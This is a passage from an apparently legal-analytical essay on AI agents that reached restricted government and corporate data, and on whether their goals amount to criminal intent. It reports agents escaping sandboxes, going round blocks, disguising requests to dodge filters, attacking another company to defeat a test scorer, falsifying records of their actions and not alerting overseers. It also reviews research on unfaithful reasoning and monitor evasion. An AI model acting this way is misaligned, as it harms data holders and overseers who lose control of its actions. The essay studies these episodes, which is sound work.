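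The agent's earlier failure at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might show that it had already been refused access on the same task, but the evidence is unclear. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, a report for the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security, found that agents had entered the institute's pre-production system, where staff prepare material before it goes live. Some of the requests returned data, but as far as the investigators knew, all of it was already public. Information Age instead described a failed attempt to reach non-public data, so the two accounts may concern different episodes. The investigators also found a message of 21 June, within days of the Medicare access, in which an agent on a public wiki asked for exact prescription figures from the institute and for ways to retrieve them. Other agents were evidently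 working on similar questions, so several agents may have made some of the attempts that look like one agent's persistence.

Nobody has reported that the Medicare agent hid anything. OpenAI reconstructed the episode from its own records, which suggests that the records survived. It would help to know what final answer the agent gave and whether it said where the answer came from.

### How agents have behaved in developers' tests

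Other agents have also treated obstacles as something to get past. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) described disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers about models that tried to cheat on tests of their cybersecurity skills. Four organisations reported the behaviour, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. But these tests are an imperfect guide to ordinary tasks, because they invite a model to attack something. A model that attacks the wrong thing during a test has misjudged the scope of its instructions, which is quite different from breaking into a health authority because a journalist wanted a number.

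OpenAI has also described models that got out of their sandboxes without hiding it. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that they did so largely to report that they had finished the work. One left its sandbox to submit a proposed code change to a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and six later record-breaking entries used that change. Models that cheated on tasks also admitted it, in some cases directly to the user.

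We can't conclude from known incidents that agents usually own up, because agents that successfully hide what they did are never counted. As thezvi pointed out, models may also escape for other reasons, "except we do not find out about those incidents".

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were less open. According to Axios, only a handful of roughly 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI to their unsanctioned coordination, and none did. Some asked one another what was allowed, and one dropped a plan to email a real person after another agent vetoed it. This resembles stopping to ask, except that the agent that answered had no more authority than the one that asked.

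Agents that companies use for everyday work can leak restricted data without meeting any barrier. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It collected settings from across the computer instead and leaked live passwords. It read entire configuration files repeatedly, over ten sessions. The first time, this looks close to a stumble, although a password is a fairly plain sign that data is restricted. By the tenth it is harder to excuse, but an agent that keeps no memory between sessions may meet the problem as new each time. The people running it can remember, so a warning that doesn't carry over to the agent's next session may still matter a good deal in judging the deployer.

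None of these accounts gives the rate at which agents go round barriers. The 7 per cent in the Hugging Face case is a share of examined transcripts, all from agents involved in one unusual episode. To measure a rate, a developer could give the hospital request to thousands of copies of an agent, publish the figure in half the runs, put it behind a login in the other half, and count how many agents stop. Even a very low rate could matter, because at one in a million, two billion runs would produce 2,000 cases.

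OpenAI could tell that something was wrong without a precise rate. According to its own account of the Hugging Face intrusion, an internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May, about three weeks before the Medicare access. That earlier observation is relevant to what the company should have foreseen.

### Public and non-public data on government websites

On 25 September, a day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also dealt with US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had accessed publicly available information on two sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, as well as Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and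 no changes to SEC data or systems.

These findings come from OpenAI's review of its own agents, and the detailed assurances concern only the SEC. If the findings are right, the SEC episode involved no restricted data, and the complaint can only be about how the agents behaved while collecting public data. OpenAI also cautioned that notifying an organisation does not mean a security incident took place. It said most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research on public web pages.

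OpenAI's disclosure of 2 October was more serious. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the company revealed that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June and reached non-public historical bushfire data. It was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had given notice about. The company acknowledged that the access was unauthorised, but that leaves open whether the agents stumbled on the data or went round a block to get it.

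Outside researchers have made broader claims. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office and failed. The department told Huamani and Burke that its reviews had found no evidence of any impact. Majid and colleagues later examined archived requests from 17 June and also found attempts but no confirmed extraction of extra records. The failure limits the harm but does little to improve how the agents' conduct should be judged, because an agent that tries to get round a restriction and fails has behaved in much the same way as one that succeeds.

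Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York. It described agents using sites in unintended ways and "sometimes violating explicit usage policies". It conceded that some of the activity was not clearly attributable to OpenAI, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the report. Breaking a usage policy is the weakest of these allegations, since an agent may never have opened the policy page.

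### The UN data hub

The most detailed outside account of persistence is *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026). Rowan H-J counted more than 16,500 scans, made between 13 April and 19 June, of the online hub where the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) publishes trade and development statistics. The agents were probably looking for statistics on subjects such as food trade and countries' productive capacity.

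Rowan H-J considers it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one scan, a user on a public wiki created a page listing the exact addresses that the scans had used. Access logs link 54 network addresses to that page and related activity, and 45 of them had also been used to edit another wiki in an episode that OpenAI has confirmed was the work of its agents. Some of the agents' file names also referred to ChatGPT or OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone can choose a file name. The overlap in network addresses is more persuasive, although the addresses belonged to a commercial cloud service that rents computers to many customers.

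The scans average only about 240 a day, so their number is weaker evidence that the agents went round a block than the way their behaviour developed. According to Rowan H-J, the agents got past restrictions on the hub, refined their methods to retrieve more from each scan, and disguised requests to avoid a filter that did not exist. The disguised requests are hard to place in the four grades because the agents behaved as if there were a barrier when there was none. If the grades depend on what the agent recognised, a mistaken belief in a barrier should count against the agent almost as much as a correct one.

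The data hub's statistics, however, are meant for the public. 澎湃新闻 (The Paper)'s *独立报告：OpenAI智能体攻击联合国网站* (2026) quoted Alex Stamos, who teaches cybersecurity at Stanford University. Stamos thought the conduct came close to hacking but was very aggressive data collection. That seems fair, because the agents used methods that the site's operator had expressly prohibited but apparently sought nothing secret. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the findings and had contacted the UN, whose representatives had not yet commented.

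### The count of 55

*OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports the largest figure, from the company Asymmetric Security, which found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 targeted websites between March and 20 September. The targets included the FBI's crime data explorer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Most of the data the agents collected was public, according to Asymmetric's initial findings.

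The total of 55 mixes ordinary collection of public data with conduct that a data holder would have good reason to resent, so it is not a count of break-ins. In their fuller report, Majid and colleagues describe the agents as "probing" several of the best-known sites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency, and distinguish this from successful access to pre-production systems. On Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data website, the investigators found attempts to reach files that might have held non-public information, but no evidence that any succeeded. The total should not be added to the other counts, because the UN hub and the Education Department site appear in more than one investigation.

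Many of these agents had also got round restrictions set by OpenAI, their developer, rather than by the organisations that held the data. The investigators found that when agents struggled to retrieve information, they used outside services to escape the intended limits of their sandbox. An agent can do this and then read only what any visitor to a website may read. The data holder may then have no complaint, but the developer has learned that its restrictions do not work. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied", so in other cases the agents may have had few restrictions to escape.

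Majid and colleagues worked for 48 hours and used only publicly available data. They warn that some of the agents' tactics left records erased or inaccessible, so public information alone cannot rule out access to sensitive data. But a missing record is not evidence that an agent took anything. Even a complete public record would mostly show requests and sometimes responses. It would rarely show the instruction that started the task, or whether the agent had treated an error as a fault or a refusal. OpenAI has the prompts and whatever reasoning its systems recorded, and the data holders have their server logs. Someone would need to combine these records to determine in how many of the 55 cases an agent identified a block and then went round it.

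## Whether the agent's goal counts as intent

Suppose the combined records of OpenAI and Services Australia showed that the Medicare agent had recognised a refusal and then looked for another way in. A human researcher who did that could hardly deny intending to get in. It is less clear that the same conduct would show intent in an AI agent, or that a court would consider the agent's goal, which was only to find a figure for medical spending.

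### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers usually distinguish four kinds of fault. A person acts with purpose if they mean to bring something about, and with knowledge if they are aware that a fact is true or that a result is practically certain. They are reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

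Four people could open the health authority's unreleased spreadsheet on purpose and differ only in their attitude to the missing permission. For a journalist who opens it because it is secret, the lack of permission is part of the purpose. A researcher who reads "Draft, not for release" and carries on knows permission is missing, but would have been just as happy to have it. A colleague who suspects the folder is for staff and decides not to check is reckless, and someone who never notices the warning is at most negligent. An offence can require one state of mind about the access and another about the permission.

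Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. "Intention" therefore includes some of what other legal systems call knowledge. The Code treats conduct as criminally negligent only if it falls so far short of reasonable care that it merits punishment.

### Motive and the Cuthbert case

A motive is a person's reason for doing what they intend to do. A son who forges his mother's signature to pay her hospital bill has a kind motive, but he still intends to forge it. Courts generally consider motive when they choose a sentence rather than when they decide guilt.

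The British case of Daniel Cuthbert shows that a good motive may not prevent a conviction. On New Year's Eve 2004, Cuthbert, a security consultant in London, donated to victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami through a website. *Tsunami hacker convicted* (Oates, 2005) reports that he began to worry the site was fake when no thank-you or confirmation page appeared. He tested its security twice, which set off an alarm in a server room at the telecommunications company BT, and BT contacted the police.

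In October 2005 District Judge Quentin Purdy convicted Cuthbert under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, "with some considerable regret". Purdy accepted that Cuthbert's aim might have been benevolent, but held that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence" (quoted in iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction*). Cuthbert had at first lied to the police, which did not help his case. Purdy fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. Cuthbert had already lost his job because of the arrest.

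Purdy found that Cuthbert had intended to secure access "in an unauthorised way", so this wasn't quite strict liability, which is guilt without any fault element. Cuthbert's lawyer complained that the case came close to it, but his real complaint was that having a decent reason made no difference. Peter Sommer, an expert witness for the defence, told Oates that the judge had understood the issues but taken a very strict view of the Act's wording.

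iTnews describes this as the first conviction for attempted rather than actual access. The distinction made no difference to guilt, because the British offence is complete before anyone gets in. The decision of a magistrates' court does not bind other courts, but it is hard to see how the wording would allow a defence of good motive.

The Medicare agent's research purpose, like Cuthbert's worry about fraud, is a motive. If an OpenAI employee had personally done what the agent did, knowing that the files were off limits, a British court would not have accepted the search for a health statistic as a defence. The argument that the agent was "only doing research" may affect how harshly people judge the incident, but it doesn't show that the access was unintended.

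### What the access offences require

*Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) quotes the CFAA as applying to "whoever . . . intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. It is not obvious whether "intentionally" covers only the access or also the lack of authorisation. If it covers only the access, a person who enters a system honestly believing they are allowed to is guilty, just as someone who walks into the wrong hotel room has still walked in intentionally. If it covers both, honest belief is a defence.

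The wider reading is more likely to prevail. Ruan v. United States (2022) involved doctors accused of prescribing opioids without a proper medical purpose. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. The case concerned a drugs statute, but authorisation also separates ordinary behaviour from a crime when someone accesses data.

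The British and Australian offences are clearer. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the defendant must intend to secure access to a program or data and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular program, data or computer. Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code requires the person to intend to cause the access or modification and to know that it is unauthorised.

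| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Intention | Disputed; probably knowledge |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intent to secure access to any program or data | Knowledge at the time |
| Australia: Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Intention to cause access or modification | Knowledge |

Liability does not require anyone to want the access to be unauthorised. But recklessness about permission is not enough in Britain or Australia, and probably not in the United States. Someone who starts an agent knowing that it might enter a government server does not thereby know that it will enter without authorisation.

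### The argument that nobody is guilty

These requirements give a developer a simple defence:

1. The offence needs a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised.
2. The agent is not a person.
3. No human intended that access.
4. Therefore there was no offence.

The defence can also arise outside laboratory tests. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant works with many other agents, and three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The householder did not know about this, and no developer chose the contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist.

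The statutes themselves require intention and knowledge, though there is some doubt about whether US law requires knowledge. A prosecutor could look for an offence with a weaker fault element, but the related offences offer little help. For example, the CFAA punishes reckless damage only if it results from intentional access without authorisation.

A federal appeals court has now said directly that an AI agent is not a person. In Amazon v. Perplexity, a civil case under the CFAA, Amazon sued the maker of an AI shopping assistant that uses customers' Amazon accounts at their request. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court relied on a statutory definition of "whoever" that includes companies and partnerships but not software.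 Arbel and colleagues want legislatures to create a kind of corporation that AI agents would run, humans would own and people could sue in its own name. Such a law would change who could be a defendant, but prosecutors cannot use it now.

The remaining claim, that no human intended the access, is much easier to attack. One objection relies on the doctrine of innocent agency. If a poisoner gives an unsuspecting nurse a doctored syringe and the nurse injects the patient, the poisoner is the murderer. Someone who sends an AI agent to steal files has no better defense. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, a court doesn't need the doctrine, because a person who uses a tool to do something has done it themselves.

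Innocent agency therefore defeats the defence when a guilty person acts through an agent, but not when that person is innocent too. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user, who had directed the assistant there, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). A shopper who asks an assistant to buy something on Amazon intends it to reach the checkout. But in the Medicare case, the reported request was for information about spending, which does not imply an intention to read a server's program files.

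Wilful blindness is a more serious objection for developers. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided learning it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An OpenAI team had seen disallowed internet access in late May, so somebody at the company had reason to worry before the Medicare access in June. But the team could have seen some agents misuse the internet without believing that this run would probably break into something, and slow investigation is not deliberate avoidance. Internal messages in which a manager told staff not to look would strengthen the case for wilful blindness. Even then, wilful blindness would establish only knowledge, and a prosecutor would still have to prove an intention to cause access.

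A prosecutor also cannot use what OpenAI learned later. The company's security team knew by 12 August what had happened on the Australian server, but the person who causes the access must have the guilty state of mind when they cause it.

Corporate fault is the objection most likely to succeed in Australia. Under the Criminal Code, a court attributes intention or knowledge to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaking the relevant law, or failed to maintain one that required compliance. A company can therefore have the required intention in law even if no individual had it.

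OpenAI could reasonably reply that the Code attributes to a company the physical acts of its employees, agents and officers, and that an AI agent is legally none of these. A prosecutor could answer that an employee started the run and that, in Australia, a substantial contribution to access counts as causing it. OpenAI's better reply is that a company can tolerate risky experiments without tolerating unauthorised access. If the company tried to restrict its agents, even badly, that would be evidence against a culture that permitted such access.

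American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this when deciding whether a bank knew about its reporting duties. Courts have been more reluctant to combine several people's innocent states of mind into an intention. They also tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, a principle called lenity. According to McCarthy, the Ninth Circuit relied on lenity in the Amazon case because it worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users of agents criminals.

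On the public evidence, the argument that nobody is guilty probably works for the individual OpenAI employees in the Medicare case. It is weaker for the company under Australian law, because the Code allows a court to find corporate intention even if no individual had it. The argument could fail altogether if the unpublished prompt turned out to be a request to get the figures by any means necessary, because a general intention to get into whatever system holds them may be enough.

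### Whether an agent can have intentions at all

At the Amazon hearing in June 2026, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that Hinderaker found the case difficult because Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind.

The court decided the case without answering him. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a protected computer. That is right about who can break this law, but being a legal person differs from having intentions. A company is a legal person without a mind of its own, and a four-year-old who hides a sibling's toy does so intentionally but cannot be prosecuted.

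Some philosophical accounts of intention fit software better than others. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to do something has to work out how to do it, rules out options that would get in the way, and tracks whether the attempt is succeeding. Someone who merely expects a result does none of this. For example, a person who drives to work expects to wear down the tyres, but doesn't look for a rougher road if they wear slowly.

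This test is useful for the Medicare agent because it doesn't require looking inside the agent. If access was only a side effect, a block should have made the agent stop or turn to another source. According to Albanese, it instead tried other ways to get access, and the test file looks like a way of tracking whether an attempt had worked. By Bratman's standards, the access was part of a plan. The main doubt is whether the agent was committed to that plan or only chose a plausible next step each time, which may be hard for outsiders to tell.

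In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. For example, people can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen. Similarly, someone who assumes that an AI agent wants a spending figure can predict that it will try another route if the first one fails.

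Dennett's account explains why investigators naturally speak of what an agent wanted. But it applies very broadly. Under it, a chess program intends to take a queen, and perhaps a thermostat intends to warm a room, and neither is a good model for criminal guilt. Showing that an agent acts for reasons in this sense therefore doesn't show that anyone should blame it.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs, at least, lack intentions in the way humans have them, and that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are responsible. They worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by having a program act for them, and they propose objective standards of behaviour instead. Ryan Calo made a similar point in 2015, writing that "little is gained, and much is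 arguably lost," by pretending that robots have anything like intent (quoted in Arbel and colleagues).

Arbel and colleagues think this overlooks the agent's own goals, which may differ from those of its developer or user and which guide many decisions that no human reviews. They want the law to respond to those goals directly, by imposing penalties that make harmful behaviour counterproductive for the agent. The agent does not have to be conscious for this to work, because a penalty can deter any system that competently avoids losing what it needs.

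The two sides disagree less about how agents behave than about what the word "intent" should be used for. Ayres and Balkin are right that calling the Medicare agent's behaviour intentional would not produce a guilty defendant. But refusing to call it intentional obscures the difference between an agent that looks for a way past a block and one that opens the wrong file by mistake, and a developer needs to know which it has when deciding what to fix.

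### A formal test on the spending figures

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) formalizes the ordinary idea of acting for a reason. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when it takes an action that it would not have taken if the action made no difference to that outcome.

Intended actions and intended outcomes have separate definitions. An action is intended if the agent had at least one alternative and expected none to turn out better. The definition for outcomes compares what the agent did with an imagined case in which it does something else, but one feature of the world still turns out as it would have after the original action. If the agent would be at least as well off in the imagined case, it had no further reason to perform the action, and that feature was what it was trying to affect. The full definition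 uses the smallest set of such features, so that it also covers agents with several aims at once.

We can apply this to an agent whose goal is to get spending figures and that finds them only in a restricted area. In this example, the agent assigns a value of 10 to having the figures, −1 to the effort of getting in, and 0 to breaking the data holder's rules.

| Case | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
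| It enters the restricted area and gets the figures | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| It stops and has no figures | 0 |
| It stops, but the figures are available elsewhere | 10 |
| It stops, but the restricted file reaches it anyway | 10 |
| It stops, but the data holder's rule is broken anyway | 0 |

The agent intended to enter, since it could have stopped and entering was worth 9 to it, compared with 0 for stopping. It also intended to get the figures, because it would have done better to stop if they had been available elsewhere. By the same calculation, it intended to get the restricted file, because the file contains the figures. It did not intend to break the rule, since breaking the rule had no value to it in itself.

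In this example, the agent would not have entered if the figures had been available elsewhere. It had no interest in restricted data for its own sake, but that is not a defence, because it still entered deliberately, as a means to an end. If it would have entered anyway, the access would also have been deliberate, and more worrying, because the agent must have had some other reason for going in.

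Access would be unintended if it were a by-product. For example, an agent might download a public folder to get one table and also receive a restricted file that happens to be in the folder. The restricted file alone would be worth nothing to the agent, so the test correctly classifies this access as unintended.

The result also depends on which alternatives one considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who saves one person instead of two because saving the two would ruin his new shoes. Compared with doing nothing, he seems to have intended only to save a life. Compared with saving the two, he also intended to save his shoes. If the spending agent could have asked the authority for the figures and waited a week, then it entered intending to avoid the wait as well as to get the figures.

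*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also defines intention by an agent's reasons for its choice, and explicitly includes instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. In the paper's diagrams, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can influence the outcome and the outcome influences how well the agent does. Access to the spending file meets both conditions. The definitions are meant to apply to real systems, including agents built on language models.

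The arithmetic is easy because the numbers are invented. Nobody can directly measure how much a language model values a spending figure, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume an agent that maximises expected value, which a language model may not do. A developer could test the prediction by running the task many times, with the figures freely available in half the runs, and comparing how often the agent entered the restricted area. This test requires the original model, but after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, so outside investigators could not run it. There are good security reasons for restricting access to such a model, but doing so also removes the best way to find out why it acted as it did.

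### What recorded reasoning can prove

The best evidence of an agent's motive comes from that intrusion, which was part of a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Three investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less interested in stealing the answers.

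The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were impossible to exploit in the required way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found one within hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. To defeat this check, which OpenAI had never switched on, they attacked another company in search of information about the scorer.

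According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort. A person who did the same would have intended to gain access, with something close to knowledge that it was wrong. Knowing that an act is outside one's instructions is not quite the same as knowing that the data holder forbids it, but a person who claimed to have noticed only the instructions would be hard to believe. The agents wanted a better score rather than stolen answers, but that is again a matter of motive, and Cuthbert's motive was far better.

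The situation also did not force the agents to go ahead with the activity. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quoted one agent's reasoning that the activity was malicious and that the agent should stay out of it. Other agents in similar circumstances went ahead.

The weight of this evidence depends on whether the recorded reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the behaviour. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the transcript would have misled a reader about why the model chose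 its answer.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model can answer one without much written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that hiding is much harder when a model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. Finding a way into a server over many steps is closer to that kind of task. Both studies used older models, so their percentages are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, but the distinction between reasoning a model needs for the task and reasoning that only accompanies its answer should still hold.

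In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions. Reassuringly, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wrote openly about whether its reasoning was being logged. The investigators don't know why the agents behaved this way, but suggest that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on recorded reasoning may have contributed. If so, agents may not be as candid when a company trains its models differently.

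Someone also has to read the transcripts, many of which run to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A court that relied on such summaries to judge an agent's motives would be using a source that is often biased in the agent's favour.

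Greenblatt's summary, also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An overly charitable reader could get that impression even if the agents had this motive more often. The finding that the agents wanted to understand the scorer is better supported, because their reasoning, their messages to one another and the tasks they divided among themselves all suggest it.

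OpenAI has not published the Medicare agent's reasoning, so even if the agent's research goal was credible, outsiders cannot check whether it recognised that the files were off limits.

### What an innocent goal excuses

An innocent goal can rule out the more serious offences. British law has a separate crime of unauthorised access with intent to commit a further offence, such as fraud, and American law increases the penalty when the access is for private financial gain. Someone who only wants a health statistic of the kind usually published has neither aim, and can expect a lighter sentence for the basic offence, as Cuthbert's £400 fine suggests.

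An honest mistake about permission excuses the basic offence, because the required knowledge is missing, but an innocent goal alone does not. Innocent goals and honest mistakes often occur together, since someone doing ordinary research is more likely than a thief to reach a restricted file without realising it is restricted. A researcher who has understood a refusal can no longer claim to have made that mistake.

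Even that understanding in an AI agent does not make any person guilty. OpenAI's criminal liability for the Medicare access would depend on what its employees intended and knew, or on what Australian law attributes to the company. The agent's goal is at most evidence of these. A harmless goal makes it more believable that nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in, but it is not evidence that the employee who wrote the prompt took care over what the agent might do to answer it.

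## What the user's prompt makes the user responsible for

Someone who worked for OpenAI wrote the Medicare prompt, but most prompts come from outsiders, such as shoppers or journalists, who type a sentence and see little of what the agent then does. Users can pass on permission they hold, for example to use an online account, by prompting the agent. Users who ask for something wrong may also be responsible for it, whether or not they had any permission to pass on. American courts have so far dealt mainly with users passing on permission, in disputes about software that uses other people's accounts.

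### How far a user's permission goes

Lawyers call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it on their behalf the agent, a much older use of the word than the one in "AI agent". Under the usual American rule, an agent's authority covers what the principal has asked for, plus acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The rule comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that courts often follow, and the lawyer Zefang Wu quotes it in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*.

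Suppose a woman away from home gives a neighbour her key and asks him to fetch a parcel from her hallway. He may switch on the light and move a bicycle out of the way, although she mentioned neither, but he may not read her letters just because the key lets him reach them. If the parcel has gone to the flat upstairs by mistake, her permission does not entitle him to go in and get it, since she has no right to enter that flat herself.

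Online accounts work in much the same way. A customer who asks an AI agent to pay the electricity bill lets it log in, open the billing page and make the payment. The request doesn't cover changing the customer's address, and the customer can't give the agent permission to open another customer's bill. Kerr, who regards a login as the main boundary on the web, similarly writes, in a passage that Wu quotes, that a third party who uses an account with the holder's consent has "narrower rights" and may act only for that person.

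The comparison with a neighbour is imperfect, because an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", since a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. Applying this rule requires knowing who is using the program, but when a customer types one sentence and a company's servers determine every click, the user could be either the customer or the company.

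### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Permission from the platform, the company that runs the website, counts as well as permission from the account holder. The platform owns the computers and may have its own view about who should use them.

In 2008 Power Ventures ran a site where people could see their contacts from several social networks in one place. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send their friends invitations to a promotion. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

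In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power had broken the CFAA, but only after it received the letter. Until then, Power could reasonably think that its users' consent was enough. Afterwards it needed permission both from the users, who controlled their pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The court compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box but is thrown out of the bank for bringing a shotgun. The friend's permission to open the box doesn't let him back into the building.

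The shotgun example is easier to decide than the actual case, because any bank has a good reason to keep out an armed visitor. Facebook's reason for excluding Power, a rival, did not affect the result. The court did say that breaking a website's terms of use would not by itself violate the CFAA, so a platform has to do something more, such as telling the particular visitor to leave. This limits platforms very little, because they can easily send a letter.

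The same court had just decided a similar case, United States v. Nosal (2016). Former employees of the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry had used the login of an assistant who still worked there, with her consent. The court held that her consent did not authorize them to use it, because the firm had ended their access and she had no authority to restore it. It upheld David Nosal's conviction as their accomplice, although he had not logged in himself.

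### Amazon's case against Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the assistant follows in the browser on the user's computer. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the appeals court, which said the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions.

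Amazon said it barred the assistant because of security concerns about customers' password-protected accounts. Amazon sued after Perplexity ignored a letter telling it to stop, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. Amazon had also blocked the assistant for a while, and alleged that Perplexity then disguised it. In its November 2025 complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of deliberately configuring Comet not to identify its agent. Amazon also wrote that using "code rather than a lockpick" did not make Perplexity's trespass any less unlawful.

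Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying and argued that Amazon's real worry was advertising, since shoppers who send an assistant see fewer ads. Amazon could have been worried about both advertising and security, because an assistant that spends customers' money is also a security risk.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until a court decides the whole case. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on Power Ventures. Perplexity's assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but, after Amazon's letter, without Amazon's. Chesney found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's protected systems and to destroy the data they had obtained there.

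The order never took effect. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Chesney paused it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit to step in, and the appeals court then suspended it while considering the case.

### The Ninth Circuit's answer

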